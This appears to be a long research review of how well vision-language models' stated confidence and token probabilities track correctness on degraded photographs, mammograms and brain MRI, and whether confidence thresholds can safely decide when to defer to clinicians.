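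InternVL3 answered "None of the above" for most missing mammograms, but it classified real ones poorly. It chose the correct BI-RADS category for about 8% of real RSNA images, whereas always choosing the most common category would have been correct for 59.4%. Sending every "None of the above" answer to a radiologist would catch most failed uploads, but the model's answers would still be accepted for about 86% of real images, and roughly nine in ten of those answers would be wrong.

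Such a gate should also ignore the confidence stated with a refusal. When RSNA questions came with no image, InternVL3 chose "None of the above" with a confidence near zero, while Qwen2-VL's refusals had a confidence near 100. If confidence means the chance that the chosen option is correct, InternVL3's score contradicts its answer. Nam and colleagues read that answer as a fallback rather than a deliberate choice. The low score may also have signaled the lack of an image, in which case the same lack produced a score near zero from one model and near 100 from the other.

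The answer options may hide some cases in which a model detected that an image was invalid. BI-RADS category 0 means that the assessment is incomplete and needs more imaging, which is a reasonable answer for a blank picture, but the scoring treats it as a fabricated category. This can't fully explain MedGemma's result, because the model also rated 87.3% of the invalid images on the density scale, which has no such category.

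"None of the above" is also an odd way to report a missing file, since it means only that no listed category is right. On EMBED, Qwen2-VL chose it for 67.9% of exams made of unrelated photographs but never for blank or absent images. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) found that some models tested on foggy and murky scenes abstained much more readily when the option included the reason than when it was a plain "I don't know". An option such as "there is no mammogram here" might get more refusals from the same models.

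## Degraded photographs: stated confidence against token probability

As a photograph gets darker or more blurred, a model will get more answers wrong, and its confidence should fall with its accuracy. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, tested this on GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, commercial models that are now several generations old. They damaged images with random noise, blur or JPEG compression, each at five levels, and asked the models about them. There were 36 easy questions about everyday scenes, plus 29 hard questions and 13 counting questions about Groot and Valdenegro-Toro's photographs of Japan. They marked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

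On the easy questions, every model's mean confidence was higher than its accuracy at every level of damage. On the hard ones, ECE rose with the damage for all three models and all three kinds of corruption. For the counting questions, the models had to give a range they were 95% sure contained the true number. In most cases, fewer than a quarter of these ranges contained it, even when the image was undamaged.

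One of the easy questions was what was on a sheep. With little or no noise in the image, GPT-4V correctly reported an ear tag. At the next two noise levels it said there was nothing unusual on the sheep, with 95% and then 100% confidence. At the fourth it reported a blue blanket, a fabrication, with 90% confidence. It declined to answer only at the fifth, with 30% confidence. Claude's confidence fell more steadily on increasingly blurred versions of a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto, from 90% to 70% over the first four, all of which it placed in Kyoto. It placed the fifth at Lake Como in Italy, with 75% confidence.

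GPT-4V had the lowest ECE on both sets of questions, and it often refused more than the other two models. Borszukovszki and colleagues conclude that refusing can improve calibration. They left refusals out of both accuracy and ECE, so a model that declines a question it would probably get wrong isn't scored on it. Refusals can't explain all of GPT-4V's advantage, though, because all three models refused at similar rates on noisy versions of the easy images, and GPT-4V still had the lowest ECE.

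### Two signals from the same answers

Borszukovszki and colleagues had no access to token probabilities and did not report AUROC. In July 2026 Ferdous measured both stated confidence and token probability on the same answers from two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, each with about 2 billion parameters. The models had to identify the dish in each of 100 food photographs by choosing from four names. Ferdous degraded each photograph with JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation, and resampling (shrinking and re-enlarging), at three levels each. Including the clean photographs, this gave 19 conditions and 1,900 answers per model.

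Ferdous computed token probability as the average over the answer's tokens, which can hide uncertainty. Suppose a dish's name has four tokens and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5. After that token, only one of the four dish names still fits, so the other three tokens may each get a probability of nearly 1. The average is then about 0.88, although the model gave that dish only about an even chance.

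Qwen2-VL's mean stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. Its accuracy was at least 87% in 18 of them. In the other, severe low light, Ferdous cut brightness to 15% and added noise, and accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about what guessing would give. In that condition, stated confidence fell by only 0.029 and token probability by 0.057. The prompt included a sample reply with a confidence of 85, which may have helped keep stated confidence nearly constant. Ferdous acknowledges that the result may depend partly on the template.

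SmolVLM produced a readable confidence in only one of 15 pilot attempts, so the comparison between the two signals rests on Qwen2-VL.

### How many errors are behind each AUROC?

Ferdous's title claims that small VLMs know when they are wrong but cannot say so. The evidence is that, in most conditions, token probability had a much higher AUROC than stated confidence. The table gives Qwen2-VL's results for all conditions with five or more wrong answers and for three of the six with only one, with 95% intervals in brackets. The number after each condition is its severity level.

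| Condition | Wrong answers | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 (0.47–0.51) | 0.92 (0.86–0.97) |
| Low light 1 | 1 | 0.39 (0.35–0.43) | 0.96 (0.92–0.99) |
| JPEG 1 | 1 | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | 0.99 (0.97–1.00) |
| JPEG 3 | 5 | 0.88 (0.50–1.00) | 0.96 (0.91–1.00) |
| Resampling 2 | 5 | 0.60 (0.50–0.84) | 0.97 (0.94–1.00) |
| Glare 2 | 7 | 0.64 (0.49–0.83) | 0.85 (0.72–0.96) |
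| Motion blur 3 | 7 | 0.57 (0.50–0.75) | 0.96 (0.90–1.00) |
| Low light 2 | 8 | 0.61 (0.43–0.79) | 0.92 (0.83–0.99) |
| Resampling 3 | 8 | 0.50 (0.30–0.70) | 0.95 (0.88–1.00) |
| Glare 3 | 13 | 0.69 (0.55–0.83) | 0.91 (0.80–0.98) |
| Low light 3 | 78 | 0.68 (0.54–0.80) | 0.62 (0.48–0.75) |

Ferdous calls the difference statistically robust in four conditions where the two intervals don't overlap: clean, low light 1, resampling 1 and rotation 3. Each of these has one wrong answer. An AUROC of 0.92 on the clean photographs means only that this answer had a lower token probability than 92% of the right ones, and it would rank that low by chance about one time in twelve. The narrow interval is misleading because Ferdous computed it by repeatedly resampling the 100 answers. Every resample that contains an error contains the same one, so the interval can't show how the next error would rank. With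 one error, the result can just as easily favor stated confidence, as it did for mild JPEG compression.

The conditions with more errors provide better evidence. In the seven conditions with five to 13 wrong answers, AUROC averages 0.64 for stated confidence and 0.93 for token probability, and the intervals don't overlap in four of them. So the claim holds for moderate damage, at least for this model and task, although an AUROC of 0.64 suggests that stated confidence carries a little information.

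This does not hold in severe low light, which accounts for 78 of the model's 143 errors. There, stated confidence had the higher AUROC, and its interval excludes 0.5, while the interval for token probability includes it. The two intervals overlap heavily, so this is no evidence that stated confidence is better, but nothing suggests that token probability carried information about correctness that stated confidence lacked. SmolVLM's token probability was also weaker than the title suggests, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.77 in the four conditions where that model made more than ten errors.

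### Larger and compressed models

The low-light result may be unreliable. In a follow-up dated one day later, *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B again on 100 food photographs with the same degradations. In severe low light, the model got 60% right, compared with 22% in the first study. The follow-up accepts a bare dish name as an answer. If the first study marked such replies wrong, some of the 78 errors were correct answers, and neither AUROC for that condition means much. But average accuracy in the other 18 conditions fell from about 96% in the first study to 92% in the follow-up, which more lenient marking can't explain. Something else must have changed as well, perhaps the incorrect answer choices, which Ferdous drew at random.

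The follow-up compares three versions of Qwen2-VL that fit on the same graphics card. Two store their parameters in 4 bits each instead of 16, which saves memory but makes the computation less exact. The figures are averages over the 19 conditions.

| | 2B, 16-bit | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Replies with a readable confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
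| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, token probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The main result therefore held up, this time based on more errors. Ferdous also concludes that the gap between the two signals widens with model size. It does widen from 0.19 to 0.29 between the two 4-bit models, but the 16-bit 2B model has a gap of 0.39, which is wider than the larger model's. Compression had made the 2B model's token probability a worse signal, which made its gap look narrow. The 4-bit 2B model's AUROC for stated confidence also covers only the 64% of replies that contained a number.

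Ferdous then tested token probability as a deferral gate, with a threshold that accepted 90% of answers on clean photographs. With the 7B model and the same threshold, coverage fell to 39% in severe low light and 44% in severe glare, and every accepted answer was right. A gate should behave this way, although 39 correct answers out of 39 are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%. With the 4-bit 2B model, the gate accepted 65% of answers in severe glare, and 18% of those were wrong. A threshold that is safe on good images can therefore fail on bad ones without any warning. Ferdous recommends checking the image's quality before giving it to the model, which for a dark photograph could be as simple as measuring its brightness.

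### Why rescaling can't repair a constant

In the first study, Ferdous also tried to correct the scale of Qwen2-VL's stated confidence with temperature scaling, which changes the odds of a confidence $c$ with a single fitted number $T$:

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{1/T}$$

On clean photographs, Qwen2-VL was right 99% of the time but typically stated 90%, so it was underconfident. The fitted value was $T = 0.5$, which squares the odds, so a confidence of 90% (9 to 1) becomes 98.8% (81 to 1). ECE on clean photographs fell from 0.090 to 0.002.

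In severe low light, the same correction raised ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. The model stated about 87% confidence, which the formula turns into about 98%, while accuracy was 22%. A different $T$ would not solve the problem, because a stated confidence of 90% should become 99% for a clear photograph and about 22% for a very dark one, and no function of the stated number alone can do both.

Temperature scaling also cannot improve AUROC within one condition, because it keeps the confidences in the same order. More flexible methods hardly help. Byun and colleagues tried isotonic regression, which can merge neighbouring confidence values but not reverse their order, on medical image questions. It raised the AUROC of InternVL3 8B's stated confidence on open questions from 0.614 to 0.620. Improving the ranking requires new information from another signal or from further training, for example on pairs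 of clean and noisy images.

### When stated confidence does better

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence is often better calibrated than token probability. Much of the apparent conflict with Ferdous comes from the choice of measure. By ECE, the results of Ferdous's follow-up are consistent with theirs. For the 16-bit 2B model, stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probability (0.011 against 0.053), but also a much lower AUROC (0.56 against 0.95). The pattern was similar for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that Tian and colleagues tested on trivia. Stated confidence had about half the ECE (0.071 against 0.151) but did worse on their measure of how accuracy rises as the least confident answers are dropped (0.793 against 0.865).

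The models and tasks also differ. Tian and colleagues studied large text-only models trained on human feedback, and found that this training generally made Llama 2's token probabilities less well calibrated. Their questions had free-form answers, and they estimated most probabilities from ten samples. Ferdous's models are much smaller, and the prompt listed the four possible answers. This is close to the best case for token probability, because the probability was not spread over many phrasings.

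On TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4's stated confidence was also better on the accuracy measure (0.622 against 0.462). A popular misconception is a likely answer, so a high probability is weak evidence that it is true. The same may apply to plausible fabrications. Ferdous's task doesn't test these, because naming the wrong dish is an ordinary error about something in the picture.

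Dang and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability on the same multiple-choice visual questions, without degrading the images. On MMBench, a broad and fairly easy benchmark, token probability had the higher AUROC for all seven models they tested. On the much harder MMMU-Pro, stated confidence had the higher AUROC for at least four open models.

| Model | MMBench: stated | Token | MMMU-Pro: stated | Token |
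|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 0.747 | 0.900 | 0.580 | 0.442 |
| InternVL2.5 4B | 0.567 | 0.892 | 0.777 | 0.316 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.729 | 0.889 | 0.704 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.459 | 0.904 | 0.720 | 0.567 |

As in severe low light, token probability no longer outperformed stated confidence where the models were often wrong. But some of these figures look suspicious. An AUROC of 0.316 is far below chance, and Dang and colleagues' token-probability results for GPT-4o on a set of diagram questions imply that the model got only about 21% right, roughly what guessing would give. Mixed-up option labels could produce numbers like these. The team also entered a stated confidence of 50 whenever a model gave none, which may have shifted the stated-confidence results in either direction.

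*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) gives more evidence that token probability is not always a strong signal. Zhang tested six open VLMs on three visual perception benchmarks. One of them, POPE, asks whether an object is in a photograph, so a wrong "yes" is a fabrication. The AUROC of the model's highest token probability ranged from 0.544 to 0.853 on POPE and from 0.484 to 0.665 on the other two. All of these are below the averages Ferdous found on food, which were 0.95 for the 16-bit 2B model and 0.98 for the 7B model.

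Zhang also blurred the part of each image that the question was about. On 40% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark, the next-token probabilities hardly changed. Zhang then took 83 questions on which the blur had hardly changed the probabilities of one model, Qwen3-VL 8B. A simple classifier that read the output of each model's vision encoder could tell blurred images from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' most likely token changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. The encoder's output therefore contained information about the blur, but this information mostly had no effect on the answer.

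At most, this partly explains why confidence stays flat as images get worse. An answer can rightly stay the same if the blurred object is still recognisable. When Zhang blurred the whole image, as a shaky camera would, Qwen3-VL's probabilities stayed almost the same on only 6% of questions. Damage to one small area, such as a smudge on the lens, may be harder to detect from token probability than the whole-image damage in Ferdous's tests.

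## Brain scans: using stated confidence to decide when to defer

Ferdous's gate for food photographs used token probability, but a hospital that reads scans through a chat interface usually can't see token probability and would have to rely on the confidence number the model states. Two studies from a research group in Atlanta tested stated confidence on brain MRI. *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026) audited how confident models were when they were wrong. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) then measured how many answers a gate could accept without exceeding a set error rate.

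### How a deferral gate works

*Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) traces the idea of a deferral gate to Chow, who in 1970 worked out how a classifier trades errors against rejected cases. Suppose a gate accepts every answer whose confidence $c_i$ is at least a threshold $\tau$. For $n$ cases, with $z_i = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its coverage $\phi$ (the share of cases it accepts) and selective risk $R$ (the error rate among them) are

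$$\phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[c_i \ge \tau], \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[c_i \ge \tau]\,(1-z_i)}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}$$

A hospital would start from an error rate $\alpha$ that it can tolerate and look for the threshold with the most coverage:

$$C_\alpha = \max_\tau\{\phi(\tau) : R(\tau) \le \alpha\}$$

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) treats the risk as undefined when the gate accepts nothing, so a gate can't meet a target by deferring every case. If no threshold meets the target, $C_\alpha$ is 0.

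Two models with the same AUROC can have different coverage under a strict error target, because coverage then depends on the most confident answers rather than the whole ranking. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right. Model A states 95% confidence on 20 of its right answers and 90% on everything else. Model B states 60% on five of its wrong answers and 90% on everything else. Both have an AUROC of 0.625. With a 5% error target, a threshold of 95% accepts 20 of model A's answers, all of them right, so its coverage is 20%. Model B's best threshold, 90%, accepts 95 answers, but 15 of them are wrong. That 16% error rate misses the target, so its coverage is 0.

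As with AUROC, only the order of the answers matters. If model A stated 40% and 30% instead of 95% and 90%, a threshold of 40% would accept the same 20 answers, so temperature scaling can't change $C_\alpha$. But this assumes that the hospital chooses its threshold using cases with known answers. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) applied a fixed threshold of 0.8 to the scores of two trained classifiers on medical image questions. In 12 of the 28 tests where the threshold accepted any answers, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong.

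### High confidence on wrong answers

The audit used 4,032 MRI slices (single cross-sections of the brain) from 250 people, plus 70 control images that showed no brain. Six open models answered multiple-choice questions about the type of scan, the plane of the slice, whether the image was a brain MRI, whether a tumor was visible, and which side it was on. They stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The last column of the table gives the share of all answers that were wrong but given with at least 80% confidence.

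| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence when wrong | Wrong at 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.0% | 0.307 | 0.968 | 33.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 57.1% | 0.381 | 0.949 | 42.8% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 56.7% | 0.361 | 0.917 | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 56.3% | 0.272 | 0.819 | 36.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.1% | 0.404 | 0.922 | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 51.4% | 0.361 | 0.844 | 35.7% |

For four of the six models, at least 98% of errors had a stated confidence of 80% or more, so a gate at that threshold would have stopped almost none of them. It would have stopped 27% of the errors made by Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 18% of those made by the 7B version.

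The figures also limit how much more confident the models could have been on right answers than on wrong ones. A model's mean confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than its ECE, so Gemma-4-12B's was at most 97.7%. Its mean confidence was 96.8% on wrong answers, so it was at most about 98.1% on right ones, a gap of 1.3 points. The same calculation gives a maximum gap of 6 points for Qwen2.5-VL 3B and half a point for MedGemma.

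These gaps are surprisingly small given how much the questions varied in difficulty. The general-purpose models nearly always recognised a brain MRI, but no model did much better than chance at naming the side of a lesion. If stated confidence had even roughly tracked difficulty, the gaps would have been larger.

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemma-4-12B, was also the most confident in its errors. It seems to have been the most confident in its right answers too, so its confidence was high overall. It also processes images differently from the other five models, so it is hard to attribute its high confidence to greater ability.

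When the models answered in their own words, they reported a finding in 3.1% to 13.0% of the cases where the labels justified none. Gemma-4-12B was near the top, at 12.7%. The audit gives no confidence figures for these fabricated findings.

### Searching for a threshold

*Answer or Defer?* concentrates on the tumor question, which was whether a slice showed a tumor or gross abnormality. The answers can be used to compare fabrications with omissions, because a "yes" about a healthy brain is a fabricated finding and a "no" about a slice with a tumor is an omission.

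The study used 3,888 slices, 2,682 from healthy volunteers and 1,206 from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumor. Experts had outlined the tumor and treatment-related changes in the patients' scans. A slice counted as positive if the outlined area was at least 25 square millimetres, and 840 of the patients' slices (70%) were positive. The researchers tested the audit's six models and two others that reason in writing before they answer, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Qwen3.6-27B.

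| Model | "Yes" on positive slices | "No" on patients' negative slices | "No" on volunteers' slices | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 8B | 42.3% | 61.5% | 95.7% | 0.88–0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 19.8% | 87.2% | 70.7% | 0.67–0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.2% | 98.4% | 83.7% | 0.67–0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.9% | 47.3% | 27.4% | 0.87–0.89 |
| MedGemma 4B | 42.4% | 81.4% | 72.7% | 0.95 |
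| Gemma-4-12B | 61.6% | 70.2% | 52.5% | 0.92–0.94 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 63.7% | 57.3% | 62.6% | 0.80–0.81 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.0% | 60.1% | 69.0% | 0.95–0.96 |

The models did poorly at this task. Qwen3.6-27B had the highest accuracy on the patients' slices, at 66.3%, but answering "yes" every time would have been right for 69.7% of them. Mean confidence hardly differed between the patients' positive slices, their negative slices and the volunteers' slices, so the ranges in the last column are narrow.

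On the patients' slices, even the answers at each of the eight models' highest stated confidence were wrong more than 5% of the time, so no threshold met a 5% error target. With a 10% target, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the slices and every other model at most 2.5%. With a 20% target, Qwen3.6-27B could keep 57.8%, Gemma-4-12B 48.3%, and the other six at most 3.4%.

The researchers chose each threshold after seeing which answers were right. The zeros are therefore strong evidence against the gate, since no threshold worked even with the answers known, but the positive results are less secure. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose thresholds this way for several confidence measures, 14 of 36 exceeded their 20% error target on new questions. They also pooled 0–100 self-ratings from five open VLMs and could not certify a threshold that would keep errors below 20% on any of three medical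 benchmarks.

Label errors could affect the 5% result most. The experts drew their outlines using several types of scan, but the model saw a slice from only one type, in which the outlined area might not be visible. Treated patients may also have abnormal tissue outside the outlines. If more than 5% of the labels on the slices a gate accepts were wrong, even a perfect reader would miss the target.

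As a partial check, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues ran four models on a clearer subset of slices, keeping only positive slices with at least four square centimetres of outlined tissue and negative slices with no outlined tissue within 10 millimetres. Again, no threshold met the 5% target. Results at the looser targets changed more. GLM-4.6V-Flash's coverage at the 20% target rose from 2.5% to 56%, because the error rate of its "yes" answers was now just above 20% and a threshold could bring it down to the target. Coverage at a single target can therefore depend on one or two percentage points in the error rate.

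### Splitting the correlation

A model's stated confidence can correlate with correctness even if the model is equally confident in its right and wrong "yes" answers. The model may state higher confidence when it answers "yes" than when it answers "no", in a group where "yes" is usually right. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues separate this effect from any difference in confidence between right and wrong answers of the same kind.

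Let $q$ be the share of "yes" answers, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the mean confidence on "yes" and "no" answers. PPV is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and NPV is the share of "no" answers that are right. The covariance between confidence and correctness is $E[cz] - E[c]\,E[z]$, which is positive when right answers have higher confidence on average. Among the "yes" answers, the mean of $cz$ is $\mu_1\text{PPV}$ plus the covariance within that group, and the same holds for "no". Therefore

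$$E[cz] = q\,\bigl[\mu_1\text{PPV} + \text{Cov}(c,z \mid \text{yes})\bigr] + (1-q)\,\bigl[\mu_0\text{NPV} + \text{Cov}(c,z \mid \text{no})\bigr]$$

$$E[c]\,E[z] = \bigl[q\mu_1 + (1-q)\mu_0\bigr]\,\bigl[q\,\text{PPV} + (1-q)\,\text{NPV}\bigr]$$

Subtracting the second line from the first and collecting terms gives

$$\text{Cov}(c,z) = q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)(\text{PPV}-\text{NPV}) + q\,\text{Cov}(c,z \mid \text{yes}) + (1-q)\,\text{Cov}(c,z \mid \text{no})$$

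The first part, the answer term, is positive when the answer the model states more confidently is also right more often in the group tested. The other two parts are the within-answer terms. Each is positive when the model stated higher confidence in right answers of that kind than in wrong ones.

Gemma-4-12B's mean confidence was about 0.97 on "yes" and 0.905 on "no". On the patients' slices, it answered "yes" 52% of the time. About 83% of its "yes" answers and 44% of its "no" answers were right, so the answer term is

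$$0.52 \times 0.48 \times 0.065 \times (0.83 - 0.44) \approx +0.006$$

On the volunteers' slices, it answered "yes" 47.5% of the time. Every "yes" was wrong and every "no" was right:

$$0.475 \times 0.525 \times 0.065 \times (0 - 1) \approx -0.016$$

The model states higher confidence when it answers "yes" in both calculations, which makes its confidence look informative on patients and misleading on volunteers. Its mean confidence was higher when it fabricated tumors in healthy brains than when it correctly answered "no". Mason reported a similar pattern for invented syndromes. Here, the higher confidence with "yes" is enough to produce it.

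On the volunteers' slices, the within-answer terms are zero because correctness doesn't vary within either answer. The correlation there depends only on how closely confidence follows the answer. For Gemma-4-12B it was −0.821, so the choice between "yes" and "no" accounts for about two thirds of the variance in its confidence on these slices (0.821² ≈ 0.67). All eight models had correlations of opposite sign in the two groups, although for MedGemma and Qwen2.5-VL 7B they were close to zero.

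### Does any separation remain within "yes"?

Gemma-4-12B's mean confidence was 0.969 on correct "yes" answers and 0.970 on wrong ones, and 0.905 on both correct and wrong "no" answers. The means are nearly identical within each answer, but they pool patients and volunteers. From the published rates, about 1,270 of the roughly 1,380 wrong "yes" answers came from volunteers, while all the correct ones came from patients. The two "yes" means therefore mostly compare confidence on patients' tumors with confidence on healthy people's brains. The pooling also makes the answer terms above approximate.

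The gate results suggest that, among patients, Gemma-4-12B's most confident reports of a tumor were considerably more reliable than its other reports, though still far from reliable enough for a 5% target. The model answered "yes" on about 626 of the patients' slices and was wrong on about 109 of those. With the 10% target, the gate accepted its answers on about 294 slices, of which at most 29 were wrong. The accepted answers were probably all "yes", because most of the model's "no" answers were wrong. If so, the other 332 "yes" answers had an error rate of at least 24%.

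### Why a gate can fail on a new population

The patients and volunteers differ in more than disease. Their scans come from different machines, and the patients' images show only the brain, while the volunteers' also include the skull and scalp. To isolate the effect of how common tumors are, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues reweighted the patients' slices so that a share $\pi$ was positive, keeping each model's error rates on positive and negative slices fixed. With a sensitivity $s$ (the share of positive slices that get a "yes") and a specificity $t$ (the share of negative slices that get a "no"), Bayes' rule gives

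$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-t)}$$

For Gemma-4-12B, $s$ is 0.616 and $t$ is 0.702. With the original 70% of slices positive, 17% of its "yes" answers are wrong. If only 10% were positive, 81% of its "yes" answers would be wrong and, by the same reasoning, 94% of its "no" answers would be right. In that case, a gate that accepts the model's most confident answers would accept mostly false alarms and send the more reliable "no" answers to a person. The answer term changes sign when about half the slices are positive.

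A specialist clinic and a general screening service could differ this much in the share of their scans that show a tumor. The researchers did not apply the same fixed threshold to both mixes, so the calculation shows how the reliability of a whole class of answers would change, not a gate's exact failure rate. A model's error rates may also change in practice. Gemma-4-12B reported a tumor in 30% of the patients' negative slices but in 47.5% of the volunteers'.

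Testing only on healthy people would favor models that rarely report tumors. InternVL2.5 could meet a 5% target on the volunteers without deferring any slices, but it missed 58% of the positive slices. Qwen2.5-VL 7B could meet a 20% target without deferring any, but it missed 96%.

### A rule that ignores confidence

If a gate succeeds mainly by accepting one answer more often than the other, a hospital could get the same benefit without asking the model for its confidence. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues compared the gate with the best of three simple rules: accept every "yes", accept every "no", or accept everything. The table gives the results on patients when the error target was 20%.

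| Model | Answer with higher confidence | "Yes" answers that were right | Coverage: gate | Coverage: simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 8B | No | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Yes | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Yes | 85% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | No | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| MedGemma 4B | No | 84% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Yes | 83% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Yes | 77% | 2.5% | 0% |
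| Qwen3.6-27B | Yes | 80% | 57.8% | 0% |

For Gemma-4-12B, accepting every "yes" kept more slices than any confidence threshold. For MedGemma, the gate did harm. Its "yes" answers were reliable enough to accept as a group, but it seems to have stated higher confidence with "no", which was right only 38% of the time. (For MedGemma, Gemma-3-4B and the two Qwen2.5-VL models, the researchers inferred the more confident answer from the volunteers' slices.)

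The gate's apparent advantage on Qwen3.6-27B depends on the exact target. The model's "yes" answers missed the target by only a quarter of a percentage point, so the simple rule scored zero, while the gate qualified by dropping a few of them. With a target of 21%, the rule would have kept 59.8% of the slices.

Accepting every "yes" would also save a hospital little work, because a patient with a reported tumor needs a doctor anyway. Clearing normal scans automatically would save more, but at least 54% of every model's "no" answers about patients were wrong. The study's error targets count a missed tumor and a false alarm equally, although a hospital probably would not.

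### Small lesions

Small lesions are easier to miss, so confidence ought to be lower when they are present. The models detected between 3% and 46% of lesions measuring 0.25 to 1 square centimetre, and most models' detection rates rose steeply with lesion size. Between the smallest and the largest group of lesions, Qwen3.6-27B's detection rate nearly doubled, but its mean confidence rose by only 0.01, to 0.96. Mean confidence rose by 0.02 for both Gemma-4-12B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, and stayed roughly constant for the other five models.

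Even these small increases may be unrelated to how clearly the lesion showed. A model answers "yes" more often as lesions get larger, and Gemma-4-12B's confidence is about 0.065 higher when it answers "yes" than when it answers "no". If its share of "yes" answers rose by 30 percentage points, that alone would raise its mean confidence by about 0.02. Confidence could still be somewhat useful for ranking answers about lesions of similar size, which the averages would not show. But a doctor who saw only the stated confidence would get almost no warning that a small tumor was likely to be missed.

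All eight models are open and the largest has 27 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may do better. Each model also saw only one slice, whereas a radiologist can look through the whole scan and compare several types of image. More context would probably raise accuracy, but no one has tested whether it would improve the ranking of the most confident answers.

### How clinicians respond to a confidence score

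A hospital could also show the AI's confidence to a clinician and leave the decision to them. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, who judged breast ultrasound images with help from an AI classifier. The confidence score was the classifier's probability for its diagnosis, not a number written by a chat model, and the researchers classed scores below 90% as low.

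A low score reduced the clinicians' trust in the AI by 0.16 points and their agreement with it by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, compared with seeing no score. They also took longer to decide. A high score raised trust and agreement by about 0.1 points. Neither increase was statistically significant, although the paper's abstract describes a substantial increase in trust. The clinicians always saw the images without scores first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison.

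According to the abstract, high scores also led to overreliance and lower diagnostic accuracy. The evidence for this is weak. Accuracy dropped by 1.5 percentage points with high scores, which was statistically significant, and by 8.7 points with low scores, which was not. For both results to be correct, the second estimate would have to be about 30 times less precise than the first, which is hard to explain and may point to a reporting error.

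If low scores make clinicians more careful, the VLMs in the brain MRI study would do little to protect them from errors. A model that states about 95% confidence whether or not it is right gives them no reason for caution, and one that always states about 80% would encourage equal caution about right and wrong answers.

Misleading numbers may do the most harm to people in training. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written breast-imaging cases with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Early-stage residents made correct management decisions 77.3% of the time with accurate estimates and 45.3% of the time with deliberately wrong ones. For advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. An estimated cancer risk differs from confidence in an answer, and the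 written interpretation that came with each estimate could also have influenced the residents.

A model's explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which 10 readers judged 100 chest cases with help from ChatGPT models. Better explanations made readers more likely to accept the models' suggestions, whether right or wrong. In one case, four of five readers accepted a wrong cancer diagnosis that came with a persuasive explanation.

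Experienced readers can make the opposite mistake. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and, on average, performed no better with them than without them.

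## Whether stated confidence measures correctness or commitment

Nearly all the studies above treat stated confidence as an estimate of the chance that an answer is correct. The prompts ask for this estimate, but a model may produce the number some other way. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that stated confidence mostly reflects commitment, meaning how ready the model is to stand behind its answer. On this view, a model that is ready to stand behind an invented finding will state high confidence in it, however little evidence it has.

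### Answering first and deciding later

Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, adapted a design from experiments on rats, which first make a choice and then decide whether to wait for the reward. The version for language models has three steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. In a separate call, it sees the question and its answer and states how likely the answer is to be correct, using either ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or a number from 0 to 100.
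3. In another call, it sees the question and answer again and decides whether to give the answer to a (fictitious) user. If it abstains, the user gets "I don't know".

The second step's prompt doesn't mention the later decision. The third step's prompt warns that some questions have no correct option and that it is better to be safe than sorry.

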